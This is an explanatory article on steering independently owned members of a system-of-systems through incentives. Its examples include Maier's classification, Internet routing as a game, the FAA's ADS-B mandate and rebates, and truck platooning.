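# Steering independent systems in a system-of-systems by incentives instead of command

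## What a system-of-systems is and what makes its members independent

A system-of-systems is a set of separately owned and run systems that together do something none of them can do alone. Examples include power grids with many owners and air traffic networks. The term came out of defence engineering, and defence still accounts for the largest share of papers on the subject. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in the systems engineers' online reference work, reports that defence made up 18.5 per cent of those in IEEE publications from 2021 to 2023, followed by transport at 13.1 per cent. Engineers call each part a constituent system, or member. Because the members' owners have purposes of their own, whoever wants a joint result can seldom simply order it and usually has to make taking part worthwhile for each owner.

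The Internet is the standard example of a system-of-systems. It consists of tens of thousands of networks, each belonging to a company, university or government department that bought the equipment and decides how to run it. An automated count on RIPE's *routing-wg*, a mailing list for network operators, stood at 79,532 networks on 17 October 2026, as seen from one router in Japan. Engineers call these networks autonomous systems. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, the registry that hands out Internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, explained on an APNIC podcast (2026) that "autonomous" means each network decides for itself how it connects to the others. One network may buy its connection from a provider that a network in another town finds too expensive. Each network tells its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on, so every network ends up with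 its own picture of the whole. Messages still get through, even though, as Huston (2026) stresses in *BGP in 2025*, no single authoritative version of that picture exists.

### Maier's two criteria

Taken literally, the term "system-of-systems" covers almost any system. A personal computer would qualify, because its disk drive, monitor and processor are each systems. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, therefore proposed two tests to identify the cases that engineers have to handle differently.

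An arrangement counts as a system-of-systems only if its members are independent in two ways. They are operationally independent if each can still do useful work on its own when the whole is taken apart. They are managerially independent if they also run on their own in practice, with separate owners who acquire them and, after joining them to the whole, keep running them at least partly for their own purposes.

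Maier contrasts a missile with an air defence network. A missile's motor, body and sensor may each be very sophisticated, but none is useful alone and nobody operates one for its own sake, so the missile is an ordinary system. An air defence network connects radars, missile batteries, fighter aircraft and command centres. If the links are cut, the radars still track aircraft and the batteries can still fire; Maier mentions fallback modes that go all the way down to a gunner working alone with binoculars. Separate programme offices buy the parts and separate units operate them, sometimes in different armed services. The network is a system-of-systems only because its owners arranged it this way. If one authority bought and ran everything, and removed the duplicate equipment that lets each part work alone, the same radars and missiles would make up a single system.

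Maier's definition of a system-of-systems does not depend on size or distance, though earlier writers relied on both. He treats a network with one strong buyer and one commander as a single system, whether it fits on a warship or covers hundreds of square miles, and a network of independently run parts as a system-of-systems, even if all the parts are on the same ship.

Independence also costs money. Maier argues that a system-of-systems always costs more than a single system designed for the same joint purpose, because each member carries equipment that duplicates what other members have. Owners accept the extra expense when the members' separate uses are worth it. Sometimes, as seems true of the Internet, nobody pays the whole cost, so nobody has much reason to minimise it.

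Other writers use these terms differently. *Systems of Twinned Systems* (2025) uses "independence" only for the ability to operate when detached, which is Maier's operational test, and "autonomy" for the extent to which a member's own goals govern its behaviour, which is close to his managerial test. The distinction matters for incentives because managerial independence creates a second party to persuade, while operational independence gives that party something to fall back on if it refuses. If a backup generator could run alone but belongs to the grid operator, there is no one to persuade, because its owner is also the coordinator (whoever is trying to bring about the joint result).

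### Four types, and a rival scheme

Systems-of-systems that pass both tests can still differ widely in how much say the centre has. Maier distinguished three types: directed, collaborative and virtual. Dahmann and Baldwin (2008), in *Understanding the Current State of US Defense Systems of Systems*, added a fourth, which they called "acknowledged". They were describing work on a guide for the US Department of Defense, which drew on people from 18 defence programmes and offices. The arrangements they found fell between two of Maier's types. A manager at the top had objectives and a budget, as in a directed system-of-systems, but the members kept their own managers, money and authority, as in a collaborative one.

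The wildfire and ticketing examples in the table come from *Enterprise Decision-Making in System-of-Systems Considering Different Levels of Centralized Management*, by Akbari, Donelli and colleagues. The Internet and national economy examples come from Maier.

| Type | Who sets the joint purpose | Who holds authority over the members | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | The centre | The centre; members can work alone but normally serve its purpose | A wildfire-fighting force that gives tasks to fire trucks and drones from separate organisations |
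| Acknowledged | A designated manager, while members keep purposes of their own | The manager has authority over the whole, and each owner over its own system | A travel company that sells tickets and plans routes on other firms' trains and buses |
| Collaborative | The members, by agreement | No one can compel; members can refuse to serve one another | The Internet |
| Virtual | No one | No one | A national economy |

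The differences show up when a member's interest conflicts with the joint purpose. The fire department's trucks go where the wildfire force sends them. The ticket seller can draw up a timetable, but the bus company has its own goals and may be working with other partners. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary body, writes the Internet's technical standards but has no power to enforce them. According to Maier, the only enforcement comes from agreements among the big networks, which can refuse to carry the traffic of a network that misbehaves.

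The categories at the two extremes, virtual and directed, are not clear-cut. For Maier, a virtual system-of-systems has no central authority and no agreed purpose. Dahmann and Baldwin describe it as like a collaborative one, except that the members don't know about each other. A national economy meets Maier's conditions but mostly fails Dahmann and Baldwin's, since firms know their suppliers and rivals. Dahmann and Baldwin also found that the directed type is relatively rare and often not purely directed.

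Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, goes further and doubts that any organisation contains an authority of the kind that "directed" implies. Management, on this view, is always a matter of negotiation and agreement. Sommerville would sort the cases by governance instead, meaning the decisions that set goals, policies and limits, as opposed to management, which is the work of carrying those policies out in a running system. That yields another three classes:

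- In an organisational system-of-systems, governance and management both lie inside one company or organisation, though different managers may carry out its policies in different ways.
- In a federated one, the owners all sit on a voluntary governing body and agree to treat its decisions as binding.
- In a coalition there is no formal governance, and the managers keep things working by informal courtesy. If one system supplies data to others, its managers give notice before changing the format.

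A coordinator can use this scheme to decide which institutions to start building, and Sommerville warns that they take a long time to establish. However, while the decisions of a federated body are supposed to bind its members, Sommerville concedes that nobody can guarantee when, or whether, the members will carry them out. The Internet is also hard to classify as either a federation or a coalition, because it has a formal standards body whose decisions bind no one.

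Some researchers find the four types blunt and hard to apply because a single label can hide differences within a system-of-systems. Some members share the joint purpose more fully than others, and the centre may control some matters but not others. Internet registries, for example, assign addresses and network numbers so that no two networks claim the same ones, but they don't decide which networks connect to each other. A label can also go out of date. The Internet began as a directed system under a US defence research agency and gradually became a collaborative one. SEBoK accepts that most actual cases combine several types and that the mixture may change over time. The types are still used, however. An international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 21841, sets out a taxonomy of this kind, and *Agent-Based Modeling of Systems of Systems* (2026) uses the four labels to define its scope, which is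 mainly the directed and acknowledged cases.

### The member as a decision-maker

In *On the Concepts of Capability and Constituent System Independence in Systems-of-Systems*, Axelsson and Svenson criticize the field for treating independence as central without clearly defining it. They define a member of a system-of-systems as independent if it can choose when and how to use its capabilities.

Axelsson and Svenson define a capability as something a system could do, or more exactly, a process that takes the world from one state to another and needs resources along the way. Their running example is a car with its driver, who can get from A to B given fuel, a road, a map and perhaps money for tolls, quickly or slowly and by various routes. They leave the driver's objective out of the definition and criticise the current standards for including it. If a driver who has only ever commuted one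 day needs to move some small goods, the car could have carried them all along. This is encouraging for a coordinator, because what a member does today may be a poor guide to what it could do if it had a reason.

The rest of the model describes how the member makes this choice. The member perceives part of the world, such as a traffic report. It uses this to maintain a model of how things stand and how they tend to develop, so that the driver can predict a jam on the ring road by eight. It also has a notion of value, which ranks the states that might result. Because other people are acting at the same time and the outcome is uncertain, the member picks the capability, and the way of using it, with the highest expected value within its resources. It may accept a cost now for a larger gain later, as when an owner pays for new equipment to join a system-of-systems.

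Two features of a member's values matter for incentives. First, its ranking of states may be incomplete. A traveller who cares about time, cost, comfort and emissions may be unable to say whether a cheaper, slower trip is better or worse. Second, the ranking covers only states that the member can perceive. If two outcomes look the same to the member, it has no basis for preferring one, so a reward that it can't see or can't connect with its own action will not influence it. Axelsson and Svenson don't draw this conclusion about rewards, but it seems to follow. They also leave open how a member arrives at its values. The model grew out of projects on truck platooning, urban mobility and quarries, among others. It works best as a list of things to find out about a member, and it can't predict the member's behaviour until those things are known.

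It also explains why a machine often counts as a member only together with its owner or operator. A parked car has a capability but no preferences, and it takes a driver to perceive, value and choose. Likewise, a router follows the settings an engineer gave it, so a discount on connection fees would influence the firm that pays the bill, not the router. Finding the right person to influence can take some care, since different people may make different decisions. Akbari and colleagues note that responsibility for a system can pass to another organisation, or to other people in the same one, as the system moves from development into use. An airline decides how to operate an aircraft that somebody else designed, so an incentive meant to change the design would have to reach the manufacturer, perhaps through what airlines are willing to buy.

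Dahmann (2018) observed in *Systems of Systems* that greater autonomy in machines makes members more independent. A self-driving car that picks its own route does some of the perceiving and choosing that used to need a driver, though someone still decided its goal.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

A driver's gain from a route depends on how many other drivers take it. Game theory is the mathematics of situations like this, where each party's result depends on the others' choices. It replaces the notion of value with a payoff, a number for how good an outcome is for a player, all things considered. The payoff doesn't have to be money. Using numbers assumes that a player can rank every outcome against every other, which Axelsson and Svenson don't require of a member.

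Huston describes a problem in Internet routing that is easy to model as a small game. A network can announce its addresses in one large block or in many small blocks, each with its own entry. Splitting them lets the operator steer incoming traffic and can lower what the network pays other networks to carry it. But routers in the core of the Internet have to hold all these entries in very fast memory, which is among their most expensive parts, so one network's saving raises costs for the others.

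This example uses invented figures for two networks, A and B. Each has a payoff of 4 if neither splits. Each time a network splits, its own payoff rises by 3, but the extra entries lower both networks' payoffs by 2. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B keeps one block | B splits |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps one block | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| A splits | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B keeps one block, A gets 4 by doing the same and 5 by splitting. If B splits, A gets 2 by keeping one block and 3 by splitting. A therefore does better to split in either case, and so does B, whose payoffs are the same. Both split and get 3 each, although each would have got 4 if neither had split.

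The outcome in which both split is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Let A(s, t) and B(s, t) be the payoffs to A and B when A plays s and B plays t. Then (s, t) is a Nash equilibrium if A(s, t) ≥ A(s′, t) for every other action s′ open to A, and B(s, t) ≥ B(s, t′) for every other action t′ open to B. An equilibrium need not be good for any player. Some games have several equilibria, and some have none unless the players may choose at random.

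In these terms, an incentive is anything that changes the payoffs enough to change the choice. In the table, a network gains exactly 1 by splitting, whatever the other does, so any charge above 1 on splitting would make both networks hold back. With a charge of 2, A would get 3 by splitting and 4 by holding back if B held back, or 1 and 2 respectively if B split. The equilibrium moves to the top left cell, where neither network splits. No one has ordered them to hold back, and neither pays the charge.

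Many networks in the real routing table split their address blocks into more entries than they need. The October 2026 report on the RIPE list counted 1,083,516 entries, which would have fallen to 415,942 if each network had merged its own as far as possible. Some of the surplus is useful for steering traffic. Not every network has split as far as it could, which Huston attributes to heavy reliance on enlightened self-interest. On 1 November 2025 the network of the US Department of Agriculture withdrew 3,122 entries, and the next day it was announcing just 23, which covered some 3.1 million addresses. No player in the game above would do that. Either the department's engineers saw a gain that the game leaves out, such as a simpler configuration to maintain, or they valued reducing the load on everyone else.

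## Finding out what can be commanded and what cannot

In the routing game, a charge on splitting address blocks changed what both networks did. On the Internet, though, nobody can levy such a charge. Before choosing an incentive, a coordinator needs to know which decisions it can order, which it can only make cheaper or more expensive for someone else, and which it can't influence.

### The argument for incentives, premise by premise

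The reasoning behind steering by incentives has four premises:

1. Each member has purposes and resources of its own.
2. The member's owner holds the decision rights, meaning the recognised power to decide how to equip, change and use it.
3. Nobody else in the system-of-systems can override the owner.
4. An owner whom nobody can override contributes only if it prefers contributing to the alternatives.

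If all four hold, a coordinator who wants a contribution has to make contributing the better option. Maier's design rule is that designers must build in incentives for collaboration where it is voluntary. Each participant should be better off, by its own standards, inside the arrangement than outside. This has to stay true after it joins, because it continues to decide whether to collaborate.

The first premise is easy to check by asking what a member's managers must do to succeed in their jobs. In *System-of-Systems Governance*, a technical note written for the US Department of Defense, Morris, Place and Smith (2006) point out that programme managers have incentives to deliver their own systems on time and within budget. A manager who spends part of that budget making a radar work with another service's missiles takes a risk for somebody else's benefit.

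Purposes can change, however, and armed forces work hard to change them. Maier lists "Boot Camp" among the things that hold an air defence network together, since military training ties the recruit's own well-being to the group's. A gunner who has come to care about the unit does prefer to contribute, so the conclusion still holds, but the coordinator has created that preference without a payment or a penalty. The method is slow and needs people who are already in the organisation's charge, so a grid operator can't use it on the owner of a wind farm.

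Owners can also hand over some of their decision rights. The crew of a missile battery assigned to an air defence network fires when its commander gives the order, without first working out what it stands to gain. But because separate offices buy the equipment, a commander who can order a battery to fire tonight may be unable to make its owner buy a compatible radio next year. The second and third premises can therefore be false for one decision and true for another about the same equipment, so it makes more sense to ask who controls each decision than who controls each system.

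The third premise is harder to defend for directed systems-of-systems, which have a commander by definition. Maier accepts that the designer of one can require a member to act against its own advantage, "at least to an extent". Morris and colleagues think the extent is small. They describe a defence programme meant to integrate several existing systems. It has some authority over them in theory, but their owners still put their own stakeholders first. Such an owner can delay the work by giving it low priority, without refusing outright. Morris and colleagues argue from experience and don't count cases, so their argument is a reason to check a commander's authority, but not proof that such authority never exists.

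Gatekeepers and lawmakers seem to have power over owners too. A gatekeeper can shut a member system out, but the threat is only as strong as the owner's wish to take part. A law can also reach owners who would rather stay out, but it usually leaves them the choice and attaches a consequence to it.

The fourth premise has a different weakness. If "prefers" means only whatever the owner does, the premise is true by definition and predicts nothing. It becomes useful when the coordinator says beforehand what the owner would gain and lose, because that account could turn out to be wrong. Preference is also not enough by itself. SEBoK notes that systems built for other purposes have commitments to other users and may be limited in how far they can support the whole. Neither orders nor payments can overcome those limits until somebody changes the equipment.

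### A legal deadline and a rebate: the case of ADS-B

US air traffic control is a good test of how far a law amounts to a command. ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast) equipment gets an aircraft's position from satellites and broadcasts it about once a second, while radar updates the position only every 5 to 12 seconds. The transmitter is called ADS-B Out, and a separate receiver, ADS-B In, shows pilots the traffic around them. Each broadcast helps controllers and other pilots, but the aircraft's owner pays for the transmitter.

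The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation and runs air traffic control, published its rule on ADS-B Out on 28 May 2010. It gave owners until the start of 2020 to comply, though FAA documents differ on whether the duty began on 1 or 2 January. The rule requires a transmitter only in designated airspace, broadly everything above 10,000 feet and the surroundings of busy airports. An aircraft that doesn't comply may be denied access to that airspace, but an owner who never flies there has no duty to equip, according to the FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

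An owner therefore has three options: equip and use the airspace, stay out of it, or use it unequipped and risk a penalty. Let c be the cost of the equipment and its installation, s any subsidy, b the benefit the owner gets from the equipment itself, and v the value of using the airspace. Let p be the chance of a penalty and F its size, so that pF is the expected penalty. If staying out counts as zero, equipping is worth v + b + s − c and flying unequipped is worth v − pF. Equipping is the best of the three when

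c − b − s ≤ min(v, pF)

For an owner to equip, the net cost must exceed neither the value of access nor the expected penalty. The FAA puts a minimal system at about $2,000 before installation. Suppose installation adds $1,500 and the equipment is worth $500 to the owner. The net cost is then $3,000, or $2,500 with a $500 subsidy. A subsidised owner who would pay $10,000 to keep using a busy airport will equip if the expected penalty is at least $2,500. One who would pay only $1,000 will stay away however high the fine is.

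The uptake figures fit this fairly well. The FAA's *ADS-B Progress Report* (2019), a briefing for Congress, counted 98,154 equipped aircraft on 1 November 2019, two months before the deadline. Among the main airlines, which can hardly operate outside the designated airspace, 95 per cent of aircraft complied. In general aviation (most civil flying other than the airlines), the figure was 73 per cent for jets and turboprops but only 48 per cent for piston aircraft. Many owners of small piston aircraft seldom need the airspace. The FAA projected that about 90 per cent of the general aviation aircraft that regularly needed it would be ready in time.

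Many owners also waited to install the equipment because there was no penalty for doing so before the deadline. On 1 April 2019, almost nine years after the FAA published the rule, only 72 per cent of the main airlines' aircraft had it. That share rose to 95 per cent over the next seven months.

In June 2016, the FAA (2016) estimated that between 100,000 and 160,000 general aviation aircraft would need equipment, which about 1,100 certified repair stations were ready to install. To avoid a last-minute rush, it offered 20,000 rebates of $500 to owners of single-engine piston aircraft. The FAA's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance*, a 2025 filing, explains that $500 brought the cheapest systems below $2,000 while stretching the budget over as many aircraft as possible. A survey had found that a price below $2,000 would encourage many price-sensitive owners to equip their aircraft.

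The rebates went slowly at first. FLYING's *ADS-B Rebate Program Sees Dwindling Interest* reported 5,008 reservations as the first round's September 2017 deadline approached. The FAA issued just over 10,000 rebates in that round and offered the remaining 9,792 from October 2018. The FAA (2019) reported in May that fewer than 1,000 were left and that claims had risen within a week from about 70 to about 150 a day. None remained by October, according to the FAA's *ADS-B Rebates Going, Going, Gone……* (2019).

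So the same $500 attracted more interest once the deadline was close. This suggests that the rebate mostly affected when owners equipped, which was its purpose, and that the coming loss of access was the reason they equipped at all. The figures can't confirm this, because nobody compared the owners who got rebates with similar owners who were not offered one, and the news that rebates were running out may also have hurried people along.

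Installations continued after the deadline. The business aviation trade association NBAA (2020) reported that the airlines had met the deadline and that owners of other aircraft were still fitting about 3,000 sets a month that spring. By 2025 the FAA's network had detected the equipment on 137,832 general aviation aircraft. That total is within the range the FAA estimated in 2016, though it includes aircraft built since then.

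### Where the penalty model stops helping

The model describes the owner of a small aircraft well, because that owner faced an uncertain penalty. The FAA said in its briefing that controllers could still handle an unequipped aircraft safely by radar, and that any action against its operator would come after the flight. It expected between 2,400 and 6,600 of some 44,000 daily flights in the designated airspace to be unequipped on 2 January 2020. An owner could also request permission for a single flight as late as an hour before the flight.

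For a large airline the inequality still holds, but it isn't useful to the coordinator. Access is worth so much to the airline that no likely change in the price, the rebate or the fine would alter its decision to buy. The coordinator may as well treat that purchase as commanded, along with any other decision that no realistic change in circumstances would reverse.

A model that counts only money also leaves out people who comply because the law requires it. Many pilots presumably never estimate p or F. One can add a sense of duty to b, but without a way to measure it beforehand, this only makes the model fit whatever happened.

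The model is least useful where the regulator cannot impose a penalty. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that Congress has prohibited the FAA from requiring ADS-B Out on some military aircraft, such as fighters and bombers. The FAA can also authorise aircraft on sensitive government missions to stop broadcasting. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on aircraft that carry ADS-B Out. They were still negotiating the requirements for military aircraft, and the committees that oversee the armed forces were taking part.

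Congress can bind the armed services where the FAA can't, but it has allowed for exceptions. GAO describes a provision in the defence act for 2026 that bars military helicopters from flying training missions in certain airspace unless they warn nearby airliners that they are there. The head of a military department can waive the restriction for national security reasons if the Secretary of Transportation agrees.

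### Authority without knowledge

Morris and colleagues argue that a coordinator with full authority over every member would probably still steer badly, even with unusually committed owners, because a large system-of-systems has too many details for one authority to understand. They add that in the rare cases where one organisation owns everything, it tends to be too far from the details to control the suppliers. They call the evidence for this anecdotal and give no examples.

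The FAA's ADS-B rule required transmitters only in certain airspace, so owners could decide whether to equip based on where they meant to fly. Ordering every aircraft to equip would have put transmitters into crop dusters that never go near a busy airport. To order only the right aircraft to equip, the FAA would have needed the flying plans of more than 100,000 owners. Its estimate of how many aircraft needed equipment had a range of 60,000. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *NextGen Equipage* (2019) found that, less than six months before the deadline, nobody had an exact estimate of how many owners would decide against equipping.

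The FAA did know some things better than the owners. It worked with foreign regulators to find the largest undetected position error at which controllers can still keep aircraft safely apart, and it based everyone's performance standard on that limit. A coordinator can likewise give orders where it has better information than the members and leave other decisions to them, even when it has the power to make those too.

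### An audit of decision rights

A coordinator can find out what it can and cannot command by listing every decision that the joint result depends on. In most cases, these include buying equipment, upgrading it, sharing data, acting in the moment, and leaving. Joining may need a separate entry if existing members have a say in it. In the air taxi networks that Akbari and colleagues describe, for instance, the partners decide together whether to admit another firm.

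For each decision, the coordinator records who makes it, naming a person or office where possible, and who else can block it. The coordinator also records how a refusal would harm whoever refuses and how it would harm the joint result. If members differ a lot, each group gets its own line. Formal authority is weak evidence for any of these entries, and it is better to look at what happened the last time somebody refused.

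The table applies this to ADS-B Out, where the joint result is that controllers and pilots can see every aircraft in the designated airspace. The entries are based on accounts from the FAA and GAO.

| Decision | Who decides | Who can block it | Cost to whoever refuses | Cost to the joint result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the equipment | Aircraft owner | Repair shops with no free slots | Loss of access, or a possible penalty | Controllers fall back on radar for that aircraft |
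| Upgrading its software | Aircraft owner | The manufacturer, if it offers no update | The same, once the unit fails the standard | Unreliable data |
| Sharing the aircraft's identity | Owner, who can ask for a temporary anonymous address | The FAA, which issues the addresses | An application to fill in | Small; the position is still visible |
| Keeping the transmitter on | Pilot | Nobody during the flight | A possible penalty afterwards | Other aircraft lose sight of this one |
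| Leaving the airspace | Aircraft owner | Nobody | The value of access | Small; the aircraft is elsewhere |
| Equipping fighters and bombers | The armed services | Congress | No penalty that the FAA can impose | Civil pilots may not see them |
| Supplying satellite positions | The US military, which runs GPS | Nobody in civil aviation | None that the FAA can impose | Many aircraft at once may fail the standard |

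When refusing would hurt the member badly, as with an airline's purchase, the coordinator can treat the decision as commanded and check that it happens. When refusal does little harm to either side, as with owners who keep away from the airspace, the coordinator can leave the decision alone. The coordinator needs to focus on decisions that a member can refuse with little harm to itself but serious harm to everyone else.

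Keeping the transmitter on has become one of these. Anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up the broadcasts, and airports began using them to bill pilots for landings. The pilots' association AOPA counted more than 100 airports charging fees by the end of 2025, according to FLYING's *FAA Administrator on ADS-B Billing*. Pilots can avoid a bill by switching the transmitter off, and AVweb's *FAA Administrator Weighs In on ADS-B Fee Dispute* relays reports from pilot groups that some already do so near airports. Those groups want the fees to end, so their reports need some caution, but the fees clearly give pilots a reason to switch off. The FAA's mandate and rebate were aimed at getting pilots to buy the equipment, but the airports' fees then discouraged them from using it, which each pilot decides on every flight. The FAA's head told a Senate hearing, AVweb reported, that the agency frowns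 on the billing and would do more to dissuade airports if necessary.

GPS, the last line of the table, is easy to miss because it doesn't look like a member. Morris and colleagues use it as their example of a system whose owners may not know they are part of somebody's system-of-systems. GPS is the only position source known to meet all the FAA's requirements, and planned interference tests sometimes degrade it. The FAA has no incentive to offer here, so it warns pilots of the tests in advance and lets otherwise compliant flights go ahead.

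An audit also needs repeating, because the consequences of a refusal can change. It mattered little that low-flying crop dusters and gliders didn't broadcast until delivery drone operators wanted to use the same airspace. In August 2025 the FAA proposed that aircraft that broadcast would have right of way over drones, while drones that broadcast would have right of way over aircraft that don't. This would give aircraft operators a reason to broadcast without requiring them to buy anything. The FAA also plans to specify a cheap portable device for broadcasting, but its success depends partly on manufacturers. The FAA had earlier set standards for a simple beacon for exempt aircraft, and GAO found that no company had produced one, partly because of the development costs.

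### Misclassification

Maier argues that many troubled systems-of-systems go wrong because their developers misjudge what kind of system they are building. They typically think they have more control than they do. Because they believe they can give orders, they leave out any mechanism that would make members want to cooperate.

One of Maier's examples is a battle management system shared by several armed services. Engineers normally think of military systems as directed, and within one service they are often right, because command procedures are enough to make the parts work together. Across services, central authority is much weaker, and the same procedures may not be enough. The developers would then be relying on cooperation that doesn't reliably happen.

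A milder version of the mistake is to assume that members have agreed on a purpose when they haven't. Researchers built USENET, an early network of discussion groups, and the World Wide Web so that collaborators could exchange research information. Nobody controlled the purpose of either, and users soon put both to other uses, some of them illegal.

Maier's most detailed example is the International Space Station, as it stood in 1998. It looked like a system-of-systems because different national space agencies were building the parts, but most parts depended so closely on the others that they were of little use alone, as in a single system. None of the other parts could fly without one Russian component, which had to keep the whole station in orbit. NASA was responsible for integrating the station but had limited influence over whether the Russian agency delivered that component on time,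 or at all.

What NASA should have done depends on how much control it had. If it could count on every part arriving, a tightly coupled station with no duplication was the cheapest design. If it could not, Maier suggests giving the early modules their own propulsion and life support, so that the station could operate with any one part missing. This would have cost more to build, though Maier thinks the sturdier development might have offset some of the cost. Maier also suggests looking for an arrangement in which each agency, judging by its own aims, gained more from taking part than from going its own way.

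## Working out what each member gains by taking part

Maier advises making participation worthwhile for every member. To do this, a coordinator has to estimate, from each owner's point of view, what that owner's system would gain and lose by taking part.

### The participation constraint

Economists call Maier's condition the participation constraint. For a member i, it is

Bᵢ − Aᵢ − Wᵢ − Lᵢ ≥ Oᵢ

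Here B is the benefit the member expects inside the arrangement, A is the cost of adapting its equipment and staff, W is what it loses by waiting for others, L is the value of the freedom it gives up, and O is what it expects from its best outside option. Aircraft owners faced this choice with ADS-B, where the outside options were staying away and flying unequipped.

In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Svenson and Axelsson count several kinds of benefit: payments from the coordinator, customers or other members, savings in operating costs, and goodwill. They also point out that the outside option can be better than carrying on as before. A truck can belong to only one convoy at a time, so an operator who joins one now gives up any better convoy that comes along later. A vehicle in a shared transport scheme can take a child to school and a pensioner to a clinic on the same trip, so accepting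 one job rules out less. A forgone alternative, such as the better convoy, belongs in O or in L, but not in both.

A member also gives up freedom by accepting rules, such as a penalty for leaving early. Suppose the owner of a driverless taxi has agreed to carry the pensioner for 30 euros and then gets an offer of 45 for another trip at the same hour. A penalty of 20 gives the owner a reason to keep the promise, because breaking it would bring in only 25. But an owner who expects many such offers may not join at all because of the penalty. Svenson and Axelsson accept that a member should leave if the gain outweighs the penalty and the damage to its reputation, so a coordinator can't rely on the promise alone.

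The constraint has to hold for each member separately. The total gain over all members shows only whether the arrangement is worth having. Payments between members don't change that total, so if it is positive, some set of payments would leave nobody worse off. But until somebody arranges those payments, a member who would lose by joining stays out, however much the others would gain.

### Two trucks and a wait

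Truck platooning is a simple example of a joint gain that requires one member to give something up. In a platoon, a person drives the front truck and the others follow closely under automatic control, with a radio link between them. The trucks behind meet less air resistance, so they burn less fuel. The trucks in a platoon may belong to competing hauliers, and one often has to wait for another so they can set off together.

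The following figures are illustrative. The follower saves 20 euros of fuel on the shared stretch of road. The leader saves nothing, and waiting for the follower costs it 6 euros in wages and lost use of the truck. Driving alone counts as zero for both.

| | Leader | Follower | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | −6 | 20 | 14 |
| Follower pays 13 | 7 | 7 | 14 |

The joint gain is 14 euros, but without a payment the leader would lose 6 euros by taking part, so it drives on. If the follower's owner pays t euros, the leader gains t − 6 and the follower gains 20 − t. Any payment between 6 and 20 euros therefore makes both better off than they would be alone, and a payment of 13 euros gives each a gain of 7 euros.

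A better outside option narrows that range. If another truck further along the road would pay 5 to follow without making the leader wait, the leader will refuse anything below 11 from the first follower. If the other truck would pay 15, the leader would need 21 to wait, which is more than the first follower saves. The first platoon then doesn't form, and it shouldn't, because its joint gain of 14 is less than the 15 the leader can get elsewhere.

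No payment is needed if one company owns both trucks, because the company gains 14 and can tell the driver in front to wait. A successful trial within one fleet is therefore weak evidence that competing hauliers would cooperate.

### Preparing, joining and taking part

A truck owner who agrees to join a particular platoon has already made at least two other decisions. Svenson and Axelsson sort a member's decisions into macro, meso and micro levels, and they call a system ignorant, prepared, passive or active depending on how far it has moved toward taking part. The table matches the levels with the states and applies both to trucks.

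| Level | Decision | Change of state | For a haulier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | Whether to invest in being able to take part | Ignorant to prepared | Fitting trucks with radios and automatic controls |
| Meso | Whether to join | Prepared to passive | Signing an agreement with other hauliers |
| Micro | Whether to enter or leave a constellation | Passive to active, and back | Waiting for a partner or driving on |

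An ignorant system has no relation to the system-of-systems, while a prepared one meets the technical requirements. A passive member has its agreements in place and can exchange information about coming collaborations, but carries on with its own work. It becomes active when it joins a constellation, the set of members working together at a given time, which here means a platoon. Members typically move back and forth between passive and active. Their owners can also withdraw them altogether, making them prepared or even ignorant again.

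The levels depend on one another, because the investment is recovered only through gains made on the road. Suppose the equipment and membership cost 1,000 euros a year for each truck. A truck that finds 200 partners a year and gains 7 euros each time brings in 1,400 euros, so the owner profits from investing. If few hauliers join and the truck finds only 100 partners, it brings in 700 euros and the owner drops out. The remaining hauliers then have even fewer partners.

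A poor division of the gain has the same effect. A payment of 7 euros is within the acceptable range for a single platoon, and a driver who already has the equipment would take it. But a truck that always leads would gain only 1 euro per platoon, or 200 euros a year, and its owner would have no reason to buy the equipment. A payment high enough to make a driver wait can therefore be too low to make the haulier invest. A truck that leads half the time avoids this problem because it gains an average of 7 euros per platoon whatever the payment is.

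Failure can also start with the truck manufacturer. In *An Initial Analysis of Operational Emergent Properties in a Platooning System-of-Systems*, Axelsson places the manufacturer's decision to develop the equipment above the haulier's decision to buy it. If no manufacturer sells it, no haulier can get past the ignorant state. Axelsson also describes a "hen and egg" problem in collaborative systems-of-systems. Each member's gain rises with the number of other members, so those who invest early gain very little unless others follow, and the arrangement may never grow.

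### Autonomy and belonging

Boardman and Sauser (2006), in *System of Systems*, list five distinguishing characteristics of a system-of-systems: autonomy, belonging, connectivity, diversity and emergence. The first two describe the two sides of a member's decision to take part. Autonomy is the member's freedom to pursue its own purposes, and belonging is its choice to be part of the whole because it expects to gain from doing so.

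Members usually give up some autonomy by taking part. A haulier in a platooning scheme may have to reveal its routes, hold an agreed speed and keep its trucks waiting at junctions. A coordinator can therefore satisfy the participation constraint by asking less of members as well as by raising the benefit. For example, it could let each haulier set a maximum wait and a minimum payment, and propose only platoons that meet both limits. This would reduce the number of platoons formed but might lead more hauliers to join.

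The two terms are loose and give no way to measure how much autonomy a member has lost. In *Revisiting "The Meaning of Of" as a Theory*, Boardman, Baldwin and Sauser (2017) adopted the five characteristics as the basis of collaborative systems-of-systems and looked for a way to validate that choice by simulation. They noted that most published simulations model one specific system-of-systems. One such simulation models truck platooning.

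### Simulating how platoons form

In 2018 hardly anyone had used platooning in regular traffic, so Axelsson studied it with a computer model. The model used 20 random road networks, each with 20 to 50 junctions that were about 6 kilometres apart on average. Axelsson based the traffic on Swedish motorways, where by a rough estimate 1,000 heavy trucks are moving at any time, or one for every two kilometres of road. The density of trucks with platooning equipment ranged from a tenth of that level to three times that level.

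Each moving truck in the model covered one kilometre per step, which takes about 40 seconds at motorway speed, and each run lasted 200 steps. Trucks at the same place going the same way always formed a platoon. A truck that reached a junction alone had to wait or drive on. Axelsson measured the share of moving trucks that were in platoons and the share of all trucks that were moving.

In one version, the drivers knew nothing about other trucks, and at each step a lone driver waited one more step with probability p. Each time the driver waits, one step passes and the driver faces the same choice again. If no other truck arrives, the average wait t therefore satisfies t = p(t + 1), which gives p = t/(t + 1). When p is one half, the average wait is one step.

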